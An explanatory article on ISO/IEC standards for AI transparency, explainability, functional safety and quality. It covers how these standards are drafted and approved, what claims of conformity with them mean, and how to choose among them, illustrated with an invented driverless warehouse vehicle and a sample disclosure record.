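# International technical standards for AI explainability, functional safety and quality

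## What ISO and IEC documents on AI are and what force they have

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish technical standards, which are written rules, guidelines and definitions that let people in different countries build, test, buy and describe things in the same way. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other subjects. They have had a joint committee on artificial intelligence since 2017. Several of the committee's documents address how to disclose information about an AI system, explain its outputs, use it where a failure could injure someone, and specify and measure its quality.

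None of these documents is law by itself, but some can contain rules that a company may claim to have met. Others contain only information or advice, so a supplier's claim of "conformity" with one of them is meaningless.

### Four basic terms

A system is transparent when appropriate information about it reaches the people who need it. For example, a bank is transparent about its loan software when it tells applicants that software scores them, which records it uses to calculate the score, and whom to call about a mistake.

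Explainability is the property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. For example, a bank using an explainable system could tell a rejected applicant that two missed card payments pulled her score below the cut-off. A full description of the bank's software might not provide that reason.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. For example, lift doors reopen when a light beam detects a hand, and the hand is safe only if the beam, the control circuit and the motor all work at that moment. The technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469; ISO/IEC, 2024) takes its formal definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

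Quality is the degree to which a system meets the needs people state or take for granted. A dictation app that gets every word right at a desk but fails in a noisy street and drains the battery in an hour meets some of those needs but not others. AI complicates this because, as ISO/IEC point out in presenting their AI quality standard, the same input does not always produce the same output, and behaviour can change over time.

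The four subjects overlap. The AI quality standard includes transparency as a quality characteristic, and TR 5469 has a subclause on transparency and explainability as factors that affect safety risk.

### Who writes them

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. The two organisations work together on information technology through Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), which has a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal for SC 42 in November 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018. ISO lists ANSI as SC 42's secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. SC 42's job is to write its own documents and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications.

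SC 42 needed a partner for its work on functional safety because the expertise is in SC 65A, the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. In April 2023 SC 42 approved a joint working group with SC 65A, subject to that subcommittee's agreement, and launched a ballot on a document of safety requirements for AI.

Experts in working groups draft the documents, and countries vote on them, with one vote each. Each country first forms its opinion at home. India's national standards body, BIS, has a "mirror committee", LITD 30, that comments on SC 42 drafts. The OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have liaison status, which lets them comment, propose new work and send experts to working groups, but not vote.

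### From proposal to publication

In the 2026 edition of their Directives, Part 1, ISO/IEC (2026) adopted a single set of procedures for both organisations for the first time. An International Standard normally passes through these steps:

1. Someone entitled to do so, usually a national body, proposes the work. The committee's participating members (P-members, the countries that take an active part) vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting have to agree, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, have to commit experts.
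2. A working group writes a working draft.
3. The committee draft goes to members for eight to 16 weeks of comment. The committee has to respond to every comment. A chair can skip this step if the experts already agree.
4. The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote.
5. The final draft goes out for a six-week vote, after which nobody may make technical changes. If the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes, the committee goes straight to publication.
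6. ISO or IEC corrects the remaining errors and publishes the text.

A draft passes the votes in steps 4 and 5 if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. If 40 P-members vote, 28 for and 12 against, the draft meets the first condition with 70% in favour but fails the second with 30% against. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, the opposition falls to 12 votes in 50, or 24%, and the draft passes. If 14 of the 40 P-members had voted against, only 65% would have been in favour, and the draft would have failed however other national bodies voted.

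Before the enquiry, the chair must judge whether there is consensus, meaning that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. Consensus does not require unanimity, and nobody holds a veto. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months normally lapses, though it can be extended once by up to 12 months.

The second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, the AI quality standard, illustrates the pace of standards development. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 25059* page dates the start of the project to 6 March 2024. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft on 21 June 2025. The enquiry closed on 12 March 2026, according to the *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* entry from CEN, one of the European standards organisations. The same entry forecasts a European edition for July 2027. By September 2026, the software-architecture site arc42 listed the text as a final draft on its *ISO/IEC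 25059* page. If that is right, the draft passed its enquiry vote and the committee then made technical changes, because without such changes the draft would have skipped the final-draft stage.

### The document types

An International Standard is the full product of that process. It may set requirements or only give guidance.

ISO publishes a Technical Specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or a text lacks the support to become an International Standard. A TS is meant for immediate use and for collecting feedback. It needs approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting in a single eight-week ballot. A TS may contain requirements, and competing specifications on one subject can coexist if none conflicts with an International Standard.

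A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is published to meet an urgent market need. It needs only a simple majority for approval, and the committee has to convert it into another type of document or let it lapse within six years. None of the core AI documents discussed here is a PAS, but a buyer may see the label on other documents.

A Technical Report (TR) also needs only a simple majority, but it cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. It can describe what engineers do and what tends to go wrong.

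A committee can use these document types in sequence. SC 42 began TR 5469 in 2020 to gather what engineers knew about AI in safety systems, and ISO/IEC published it in January 2024. The requirements came next, as a single TS project, 22440. ISO/IEC closed it in May 2024 and divided the work into three parts. DIN describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. BSI describes the series as a guide for professionals who develop safety-related systems that contain AI.

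### "Shall", "should" and claims of conformity

The type on a document's cover limits the kinds of statements it may contain, and the verbs show which kinds it does contain. Part 2 of the Directives, the drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021), reserves "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions, while "can" expresses a possibility. "Must" is for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law, which is the reverse of what most readers would expect. A short drafting guide from ANSI adds the imperative for instructions, such as the steps of a test.

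A requirement conveys "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", and anyone who claims conformity must fulfil them without deviation. For example, an auditor could verify compliance with the invented clause "The operator shall record the date of every retraining" by checking the log for dates. If "shall" were changed to "should", an operator who recorded no dates would have ignored advice but broken no requirement. If the clause were changed to "shall keep adequate records", it would break the drafting rules, because nobody can verify "adequate". The Directives ban "sufficiently strong" for the same reason.

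So conformity makes sense only where there are requirements. TS 25058, the guidance on evaluating AI quality, is a technical specification, a type of document that can contain requirements. But ISO/IEC (2024) wrote its evaluation clauses with "should" and left out exact measurements and thresholds, explaining that these vary from system to system. A developer can truthfully report which parts of the guidance it followed, but there is no pass mark for it to meet.

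A product cannot conform to TR 5469, because it is a Technical Report, even though its clause on references to other documents has a sentence about cited content that "constitutes requirements of this document". That sentence is stock wording, which also appears in TS 25058 and in the Directives themselves.

### The core documents in December 2026

ISO/IEC published the explainability specification, TS 6254, in September 2025 and the transparency standard, ISO/IEC 12792, in November 2025. ISO/IEC (2023) issued the first edition of the AI quality standard in June 2023, and it stays in force until the second edition replaces it. The ISO/IEC report TR 5469 has no replacement yet either, and BSI's catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026. The latest recorded step for TS 22440 was on 11 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3. TS 25058 is due for revision,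 and its successor no longer has "TS" in its number. ISO/IEC plan to add quality measures to the guidance.

| Document | Type | Date | Purpose | Requirements? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | International Standard | 2022 | Shared AI concepts and terms | Concepts and definitions | Published |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | International Standard | November 2025 | Taxonomy of information to disclose about AI systems | Abstract names none | Published |
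| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Technical Specification | September 2025 | Approaches and methods for explainability | Abstract offers description and guidance | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical Report | January 2024 | AI and functional safety: properties, risks, methods | No; the type forbids them | Published, current |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | Technical Specification | None yet | Requirements for AI and functional safety | Yes, according to its scope | In development |
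| ISO/IEC TS 22440-2 | Technical Specification | None yet | Guidance on the same subject | Scope offers guidance | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | Technical Specification | None yet | Examples of application | Title promises examples | Committee draft; comments closed April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25059, first edition | International Standard | June 2023 | Quality model for AI systems | Abstract names none | Published, under revision |
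| ISO/IEC 25059, second edition | International Standard | None yet | Revised quality models | Committee-draft scope names none | Enquiry closed March 2026; final draft according to arc42 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Technical Specification | January 2024 | Guidance for evaluating AI quality | Evaluation guidance uses "should" | Published; successor in early drafting |

The abstracts of 12792 and 25059 do not make clear whether the documents contain requirements. They describe a taxonomy and a quality model, which people use to organise their own disclosures and requirements. Anyone who wants to claim conformity with either document has to buy the full text and check it for the word "shall", which marks a requirement.

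The table shows a gap in functional safety, the subject where a buyer would most want firm requirements on AI. The only published document on it in the core set is a report, which cannot contain requirements.

### The shared vocabulary

Documents by different working groups can be used together only if they use terms in the same way, and ISO/IEC 22989 provides common definitions for this purpose. NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI* describes it as a base for developing other standards and for communication between different stakeholder groups. TS 6254 uses the AI system life cycle described in 22989, and TR 5469 and TS 25058 adopt its definitions. In 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 free of charge.

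The documents share vocabulary only imperfectly. TR 5469 also imports terms from IEC 61508, so it has two definitions of "risk". It cites the 2022 edition of 22989, and under the usual rule only that edition applies. TS 25058 cites 22989 without a year, so the latest edition applies. If SC 42 revises a definition in 22989, the vocabularies of TR 5469 and TS 25058 will differ even if neither document is changed.

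### Voluntary until something makes them binding

No ISO or IEC document by itself obliges anyone to follow it. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives states this and adds that legislation or a contract can create the obligation by referring to the document. For example, a hospital's contract for diagnostic software can require the supplier to carry out the evaluations in TS 25058. The contract then makes the document's "should" sentences binding on that supplier. A regulator can impose a similar obligation on a whole industry, and European law gives special weight to certain "harmonised" standards. National bodies may also republish an ISO or IEC text as a national standard, but this alone does not make it mandatory.

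Voluntary documents can still matter in a dispute. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warned standards committees in the German occupational-safety newsletter *KANBrief* that judges and contract partners might assume a company knew about relevant non-binding content and had to observe it. On that view, a manufacturer that put AI into a protective device without consulting TR 5469 would not have broken any requirement of the report, but might still have to explain to a court why it ignored the published hazards.

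## Starting from a risk assessment and choosing the standards that apply

Few organisations need every ISO and IEC document on AI for a given system. They can use a risk assessment to choose the ones they need, because it lists what could go wrong and the core documents help with different kinds of problem. ISO and IEC have published guidance on managing AI risks and a separate standard on assessing AI's effects on people.

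### An illustrative warehouse vehicle

As an example, a driverless vehicle carries pallets along warehouse aisles where people also walk. The vehicle and all figures about it are invented. A camera on the front sends images to software that the manufacturer has trained on labelled pictures of people. When the software detects a person in the vehicle's path, it sends a stop command and the brakes engage. The basic version has no other way of detecting people. A logistics company operates the vehicle, and the company's staff work around it.

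Three of its risks are:

- Missed person: the software fails to detect someone crouching beside a pallet, and the vehicle hits them.
- Needless stops: the vehicle keeps stopping for no reason that anyone can see, deliveries fall behind, and a supervisor starts switching the detection off.
- Dim lighting: the logistics company dims its lights to save power, unaware that the manufacturer trained and tested the software only in bright aisles.

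### The risk management process

ISO 31000 gives guidelines for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on risk management* (2024), the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894:2023, adapts them to AI. It keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds text only where AI makes a difference. Three of the eight principles in ISO 31000 get no AI-specific guidance, and many subclauses are a single sentence referring the reader back to ISO 31000. An organisation therefore needs both documents, but one that already follows ISO 31000 can keep its process and add to it.

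For the vehicle's manufacturer, the process would run like this:

1. Set the context. The manufacturer decides what the assessment covers, describes the conditions in which the vehicle will work, and fixes the criteria for judging risks.
2. Identify the risks. The team lists events that could happen, with their causes. ISO/IEC 23894 has annexes of common AI objectives and common sources of AI risk to help with this.
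3. Analyse them. The team estimates how likely each event is and what would follow from it.
4. Evaluate them. The team compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks need action.
5. Treat them. The team chooses measures, writes a plan and carries it out.
6. Monitor and review. The team checks whether the measures work and whether anything has changed.

The team consults the people concerned and keeps records throughout. ISO/IEC sell the detailed AI guidance on risk identification and the later steps. The free sample includes only the headings for these steps.

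The public part is most useful on context. ISO/IEC ask for an inventory of every place where the organisation develops or uses AI. The manufacturer would list its detection software and, less obviously, any AI tool that its staff use to label training images, since a systematic labelling mistake could end up in every vehicle.

The context also includes whatever the AI system replaces. If the vehicle takes over from forklift trucks, the logistics company can compare the two, because the change reduces some risks and shifts others. Driver fatigue no longer matters, for example, but nobody is on board to hear a shout. ISO/IEC note that, within the organisation, people can lose expertise when AI supports more of their decisions, and that ready-made tools let people build AI systems without fully understanding them.

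Monitoring is particularly important for AI because systems can change as they learn, and customers' expectations and the law change quickly. A developer may not be able to see how customers use its product because of a contract or intellectual property. For example, the vehicle's manufacturer may have no right to collect images from the warehouse, in which case it would not find out that the operator had dimmed the lights. ISO/IEC want organisations to record such restrictions in the risk process.

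Someone also has to be able to act on the findings. ISO/IEC ask top management to identify people with the authority to address AI risks, and want lessons from individual projects to reach higher levels of the organisation. For example, if engineers on one vehicle find that the software misses people in dark clothing, the managers of every other vehicle with that software need to know.

### Where an impact assessment feeds in

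ISO 31000 measures risk against an organisation's objectives, which may not include the interests of everyone its AI affects. An impact assessment starts from those people instead. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), describes it as a formal, documented process in which an organisation considers the benefits and harms of AI for individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC published the finished standard, which gives guidance, in May 2025.

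The results of the impact assessment feed into risk identification and analysis. ISO/IEC describe an organisation that identifies the reasonably foreseeable impacts on people and includes them in its overall risk assessment. For the vehicle, the impact assessment would list who uses the aisles, such as order pickers, cleaners, visiting lorry drivers and one picker in a wheelchair. If few of the training images show wheelchairs, the software may miss wheelchair users more often than others, and a good average detection rate would hide this. The team would add the shortage of wheelchair images to its risk register as a cause of the risk that the software misses a person. It would then have to estimate the probability of a collision separately for wheelchair users.

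In turn, the system's risk level is one factor in deciding when to assess impacts and in how much detail. ISO/IEC refer to the subclause on risk criteria in ISO/IEC 23894 on this point. Each assessment could then depend on the other, but a short first assessment avoids this because it can show whether the system needs a full one. An organisation that reserves full assessments for "high-risk" systems should define that term in writing.

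Both the risk assessment and the impact assessment need to be kept up to date. ISO/IEC list changes after which an organisation should consider reassessing impacts, including changes to the intended use, users, data, system performance, surroundings and law. Both assessments should be repeated before such a change takes effect. If a furniture shop wanted to use the vehicle on its sales floor, where there are children, it would have to reassess before the first delivery. In the dim-lighting case, the logistics company should have reassessed before changing the lighting, but it had no way of knowing that the lighting mattered.

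The earlier privacy standard 27557 (ISO/IEC, 2022), also based on ISO 31000, distinguishes the impact on individuals from consequences for the organisation, such as damage to its reputation. The organisation then treats both in a single privacy programme.

### Two meanings of "risk"

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered national edition of TR 5469, gives two definitions of risk. Organisational risk, the ISO 31000 term, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be positive, negative or both. Safety risk, the IEC 61508 term, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment.

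TR 5469 always uses "risk" in the safety sense from clause 5.1 onwards, while 23894 uses it in the organisational sense. ISO/IEC warn in a note to 23894 that this difference often causes confusion.

Suppose the vehicle's needless stops cost the logistics company €200,000 a year in delays. The manufacturer offers a setting that requires higher confidence that the software has detected a person before the vehicle stops. This halves needless stops and saves €100,000 a year. The software also misses more people, and the team estimates that the chance of a serious collision rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 a year. A collision would cost the company €500,000 after insurance, so the expected cost of collisions rises from €500 to €1,500 a year. The team enters a net gain of €99,000 in its risk register and approves the setting.

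By the safety definition, the setting has made the vehicle more dangerous, because a collision would be just as severe as before and is three times as likely. The €99,000 does not count in this calculation. The team used a method that lets good outcomes offset bad ones, which the safety definition does not allow.

The team should first have asked whether the new probability of injury was tolerable. TR 5469 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. If the team judges only some settings tolerable, it can choose the cheapest of those.

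A team can also make the opposite mistake and apply the safety definition to its whole register. It would then leave out a breach of workers' privacy, unfair treatment or a lost contract, because none of these is physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. The simplest precaution is to mark each entry as a safety risk, an organisational risk or both, and to score the two kinds of risk separately.

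### How a list of risks relates to a list of qualities

A team can also look for problems with a quality-based approach, by listing characteristics such as robustness and deciding how good the system has to be on each. In a risk-based approach, the team starts from an unwanted event and decides what to do about it.

ISO/IEC compare the risk-based and quality-based approaches in Annex B of ISO/IEC 25059, "How a risk-based approach relates to a quality-based approach and quality models". The contents list in the draft first edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), divides the annex into a general part, a part on the relationship with standards and a comparison of the approaches. The draft second edition, *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), keeps the annex under the same title. Only the title and headings are public. The annex is informative and about three pages long, so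 it does not by itself justify buying the standard.

According to the public clauses of the draft, one purpose of the quality model is to let an organisation compare its stated requirements with a full set of characteristics and see what it has left out. The vehicle's team might have written several requirements about failing to detect people, because that risk is obvious, and none about how the vehicle recovers after a power cut. The comparison would reveal this gap, but the team would still need the risk assessment to judge how much each shortfall matters. Missing one person in 1,000 might be acceptable in software that counts visitors, but not in software that controls a vehicle.

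The vocabulary of 25059 also combines the two traditions. It defines a "risk treatment measure" as an "action or means to eliminate hazards or reduce risks". The definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, where the term is "risk reduction measure". ISO/IEC changed "reduction" to "treatment" to match 23894 but kept the safety definition. The term in 25059 therefore does not cover the good effects that uncertainty can have under ISO 31000.

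### Differences in "transparency" and "explainability"

Three ISO/IEC documents define transparency similarly but use different verbs. In ISO/IEC 22989, the shared vocabulary, a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is "made available" to relevant stakeholders. *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) uses the same wording in its clause on the concept, but in its introduction stakeholders "receive" the information. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025) uses the 22989 definition but replaces "made available" with "communicated".

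Suppose the manufacturer states the vehicle's lighting limits on page 140 of a PDF in its customer portal. It has made the information available, but it would have trouble showing that it had communicated the limits, and if nobody at the logistics company opened the file, nobody received them. A supplier who wants to meet all three wordings should send the information to a named person and ask for confirmation.

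The draft second edition of 25059 also uses the word "communicated", but it defines transparency as a "degree" rather than a property. This suits a quality model, which people use for measurement. If the manufacturer and the logistics company agree on 20 items of information and the company receives 18, they can record a result of 90%.

ISO/IEC 12792 also distinguishes a transparent system from a transparent organisation. Transparency of an organisation is about its activities and decisions, such as how the manufacturer decides that a software update is ready for release. The standard deals mainly with systems, and with organisations only so far as their principles and processes affect the system.

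ISO/IEC TS 6254 excludes transparency and general AI literacy from explainability, but includes analysis and visualisation methods as well as explanations that the system itself produces. It does not distinguish between explainability and interpretability, although some specialists do.

TS 6254 gives two meanings of "black box", which help to separate transparency from explainability. A "closed box" is a system or model whose outputs are all that a program can obtain from it. An "opaque box" is one whose structure and content do not show people how it decides. If the manufacturer published every parameter of its detection model, the model would no longer be a closed box, but it would still be an opaque one, and so not explainable, because nobody can read millions of numbers and see why the vehicle stopped.

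The source of the definition can matter in a contract. TS 6254 defines explainability itself, without referring to 22989. The draft of 25059 does not define the term and relies on 22989, as does TR 5469. A buyer who asks for an "explainable" vehicle should therefore name the document whose definition applies.

### Choosing the documents for each risk

ISO and IEC publish no procedure for choosing among these documents, but their scopes suggest one:

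1. Describe the risk as an event, with its cause and the people it would affect. Mark it as a safety risk, an organisational risk or both.
2. Ask whether a protective function controls the risk or ought to. If so, use the functional safety standards, with TR 5469 for the AI part and the TS 22440 series once ISO/IEC publish it.
3. Ask whether someone lacks information that they need. If so, use the transparency taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792.
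4. Ask whether someone needs to understand why the system behaves as it does. If so, use the explainability guidance in TS 6254.
5. Ask whether the system falls short in a way that the team can measure. If so, use the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 and the evaluation guidance in TS 25058.
6. Follow every route that got a "yes". If there were none, treat the risk by other means, such as insurance, training or a contract clause.
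7. Compare all the planned treatments and check whether any of them makes another risk worse.

The question about protective functions comes first because safety engineers reduce risk in a fixed order of priority. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, they start with inherently safe design, then move to guards and protective devices, and finish with information for users. An inherently safe vehicle might be too light and slow to injure anyone. The camera and automatic stop are a protective device, and a warning in the manual is information for users. A team that first addressed the missed-person risk by using the transparency taxonomy to write a good warning would have started with the lowest-priority measure.

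TR 5469 covers AI inside protective functions, AI that engineers use to develop such functions, and conventional protective functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. It has no methods for AI in inherently safe design or in user information. Once the team decides it needs a protective function, it can use the report to grade how directly AI affects that function.

For the vehicle, the procedure gives these results:

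| Risk | Type | Functional safety | Transparency | Explainability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | Both | Yes: the stop is a safety function | Yes: the operator needs to know when detection is weak | Yes: engineers need to find out why the software missed someone | Yes: share of people missed |
| Needless stops | Organisational; also safety if someone switches detection off | Yes: the stop must not be easy to disable | Yes: staff need to know whom to call | Yes: staff need the reason for a stop | Yes: needless stops per shift |
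| Dim lighting | Both | Yes: poor light weakens the safety function | Yes: the operator needs the lighting limits | No: the cause is already clear | Yes: detection rate at lower light levels |

Each of these risks needs several routes, but the starting point differs. For the missed person, the work should start with functional safety. For dim lighting, the quickest remedy is information. The manufacturer could state the minimum light level in the 12792 entries for a system's functional limitations, recommended uses and precluded uses. Functional safety still needs to be considered, because lamps fail and people forget instructions. The manufacturer might also have to make the vehicle slow down or stop when the camera image becomes too dark.

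Needless stops are the easiest to misjudge because they look like a nuisance, but they can tempt people to switch the detection off, which leaves the vehicle with no protection at all. A team might respond only by adding a screen that displays the reason for each stop. The screen could help staff to be patient, but it would not reduce the number of stops, so the temptation would remain.

### When treatments conflict

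A treatment for one risk can make another worse. The setting that halved the needless stops also tripled the chance of a collision. Such conflicts are harder to notice when the treatment is disclosure or explanation, because these seem harmless.

Disclosure can weaken security and privacy. If the manufacturer published exactly which shapes make the vehicle stop, a thief could halt it with a cardboard figure and take the goods. A video of a near miss would help other warehouses prevent similar incidents, but it might show an identifiable worker making a mistake. ISO/IEC TS 6254 states in a note to its definition of transparency that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements.

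ISO/IEC 12792 does not require organisations to disclose every item in its taxonomy. It gives examples of items that can be unsuitable for disclosure, such as proprietary source code or the pay of the people who labelled the data. An organisation can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each item, including whether disclosure could do people more harm than good or break a law or a contract.

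A manufacturer could also use this discretion as an excuse to disclose nothing. The logistics company cannot run the vehicle safely without knowing when detection fails, so the manufacturer has to tell it, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The general public does not need the same detail. ISO/IEC 23894 suggests that organisations can tailor what they report to different groups, such as regulators and business owners. The manufacturer could send the near-miss video to the warehouse's safety officer and give other customers a written description with no names.

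Explanations can cause the same trouble. If the vehicle stored the image that triggered each stop, engineers could look up the reason weeks later, but the company would also have a record of where its staff had been all day. Deleting the images after a few days, or blurring faces before storage, would keep some of the benefit while intruding less on privacy. Blurring might remove the detail that confused the software, so the engineers should test it on known errors first. The team should record its choice and the reason in the risk register, so that the next assessor can check whether the reason still holds.

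## Deciding what information to disclose about an AI system

The logistics company in the warehouse example dimmed its lights because nobody had told it that the detection software needed bright aisles. ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy, can help a supplier notice such an omission before delivery. It lists and categorizes the kinds of information, called "taxonomy elements", that someone could disclose about an AI system.

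### The four levels

ISO/IEC sort the elements into four levels, with one clause for each:

| Level | Subject | Main elements |
|---|---|---|
| Context (clause 7) | Society and the environment around the system | Labour practices; consumer needs; environmental disclosures |
| System (clause 8) | The AI system as a whole | Governance, risk management and quality management; intended purposes; capabilities; functional limitations; recommended and precluded uses; inputs and outputs; logging and storing; human factors; configuration management; verification and validation; comparison with alternatives |
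| Model (clause 9) | The system's internal functioning | Processing performed; dependence on other models; algorithm; procedure for building the model; computational costs; data used; functional correctness |
| Dataset (clause 10) | Each dataset as a separate item | Provenance; properties; domain and purposes; biases and limitations; societal considerations; preparation; maintenance |

At the context level, the vehicle's manufacturer might explain how the camera affects staff who work in front of it all day, and how much energy the training took. ISO/IEC define several environmental measures for this level, including power usage effectiveness, which is a data centre's total energy consumption divided by the consumption of its computing equipment. A centre that consumes 12 GWh in total, of which its computing equipment uses 10 GWh, has a ratio of 1.2, which is fairly efficient. A supplier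 who discloses only this ratio leaves out the more important figure, the amount of energy used for training.

Buyers will mostly need system-level information. At that level, functional limitations and precluded uses are easy to confuse. "The software detects fewer people in dim light" is a limitation, and "do not run the vehicle below 200 lux" is a precluded use. The logistics company needed both, because without knowing the reason for the instruction, it could easily dim the lights to save on electricity.

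Model-level information is mainly for engineers. A vehicle whose model is highly accurate in tests can still hit someone because its brakes are slow, so good figures for the model do not replace figures for the whole system.

Datasets have their own level because developers reuse them in several systems. The provenance entry covers where the training pictures came from, and the entry on biases and limitations covers how few of them show wheelchairs.

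The documentation can also be modular. If the manufacturer built its detector on another company's published image model, it could refer to that company's model-level documentation and add an entry for the part it trained itself. It would write its own recommended and precluded uses for the whole vehicle. ISO/IEC allow the manufacturer to drop the original developer's usage advice where that advice concerns other applications, but it would have to keep a warning against using the model to protect people.

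Anyone can read the names of the elements for free, but the full descriptions are in the paid text, which ISO/IEC sell for 181 Swiss francs. A team that works from the names alone may put a piece of information under a different element than its customers would.

### What it means to have "followed" the taxonomy

A taxonomy lists what a supplier can disclose but sets no minimum. ISO/IEC also point out that some elements do not apply to every system. For example, language variety is irrelevant to a camera, and a developer of a new type of system may have no alternative to compare it with. The usual questions about diversity may not fit a dataset about elderly women with a speech disorder, because it should not represent the whole population.

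The separate clause on these constraints was added late. It appears in the contents list of the ISO/IEC final draft of May 2025 but not in that of the enquiry draft of April 2024.

A supplier that discloses 60 elements and one that discloses five can therefore both truthfully say that they "followed ISO/IEC 12792". A buyer should also ask which elements the supplier considered, which it disclosed and to whom, and why it left out the rest. A contract should list the elements by name, since "transparency documentation in line with ISO/IEC 12792" commits the supplier to almost nothing.

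Disclosing certificates requires similar care. ISO/IEC define attestation as a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met, and the "scope of attestation" as what the statement covers. If the manufacturer discloses a certificate for its quality management, the certificate covers how the company is run and is not evidence that the camera detects people.

In *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, a post for BSI about the draft, Serwano called the standard a starting point, not a detailed analysis of transparency. He noted that it does not cover how surroundings affect a system's performance. The published text does not cover this either and refers readers to other standards, including the risk guidance in ISO/IEC 23894. So the manufacturer can use the taxonomy to record the minimum light level, but has to find that level by testing.

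### A procedure for choosing elements

The standard deals with stakeholders and their objectives before it reaches the elements, and an organisation can work in the same order:

1. List the stakeholders. For the vehicle these include the site operator, a safety assessor, workers, the maintenance firm and the labour inspectorate. People who never bought or agreed to the system belong on the list.
2. State what each of them must decide. "The operator needs to understand the AI" is too vague to select anything. "The operator must decide which aisles the vehicle may enter" points directly to functional limitations and precluded uses.
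3. Select the elements that bear on each decision. Go through all four levels, even if the answer for most elements is no, and keep the list of rejected ones.
4. Check the constraints on disclosure. ISO/IEC give the example of a contract that prevents a developer from revealing who funded a dataset. Restrict safety information if necessary, but do not drop it.
5. Publish in a form that each reader will use. A worker is more likely to read a card at the entrance to the aisle than a long document.
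6. Update when something changes. Name a person who owns the record, and link it to the software version.

The last step is harder for what ISO/IEC call an "evolutive system", whose behaviour can change without any action by its developer, for example because it keeps learning from its users. These changes can happen with no software release as an occasion to revise the record, so the owner needs fixed review dates and measurements taken while the system is in use.

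### A disclosure record for the warehouse vehicle

The manufacturer's record for three of these readers might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Element | Site operator | Safety assessor | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to make | Where and when may the vehicle run? | Does the evidence support the stop function? | How do I work near it, and what do I report? |
| Intended purposes | Carrying pallets in indoor aisles where staff walk | The same, with the highest speed and load in the tests | It carries pallets and should stop for people in its path |
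| Functional limitations | Needs 200 lux at floor level; misses crouching people and wheelchair users more often | Missed 3 of 6,000 standing people, 12 of 2,000 crouching and 4 of 200 in wheelchairs | It can fail to stop, especially if you crouch or use a wheelchair |
| Precluded uses | Dimmed aisles, outdoor yards, public areas, any aisle where a wheelchair user is working | Test results behind each limit | If it is running in dim light, tell the shift supervisor |
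| Logging and storing | One image per stop, kept for seven days; only the safety officer has access | Log format and complete logs from the tests | It takes a picture when it stops for you; the safety officer can show you the picture for seven days |
| Dataset biases | Few training pictures show wheelchairs | 40 of 50,000 training pictures show wheelchairs | Left out |
| Data provenance | Left out | Sites, dates and labelling instructions | Left out |
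| Configuration management | Installed version and notice of updates | Version in the tests and all changes since | Left out |

The assessor gets counts for each group because a single overall percentage would hide the worst result. Across all 8,200 tests, the software missed 19 people, or 0.23%. In the 200 tests with wheelchair users it missed 4, or 2%, which is 40 times the rate for people standing. The assessor needs the counts to work out that, with so few wheelchair tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

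That result is unacceptable however it is worded in the record. The manufacturer should retrain the software or add a second sensor. Until then, the precluded use keeps the vehicle out of the wheelchair user's aisle, rather than keeping the wheelchair user out of the vehicle's.

The three columns should come from one master record. Otherwise the manufacturer may raise the light limit to 250 lux in the assessor's file and leave it at 200 in the operator's.

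### Model cards and datasheets

Developers had forms for this kind of disclosure years before the taxonomy. Model cards are structured summaries of trained models. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), Mitchell and colleagues introduced them in 2019 to report a model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. Datasheets do a similar job for datasets. According to *AID-RT*, which proposes a model card for radiotherapy, the first datasheet standard came from Gebru and colleagues at Microsoft in 2018 and covers topics including a dataset's motivation, composition and collection method.

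A model card covers roughly the model level of ISO/IEC 12792, plus the intended uses and limitations from the system level. A datasheet covers most of the dataset level. A standard model card for the vehicle's detector would have no obvious place for the braking system, the stored images or the person to call after a near miss, because these belong to the product around the model.

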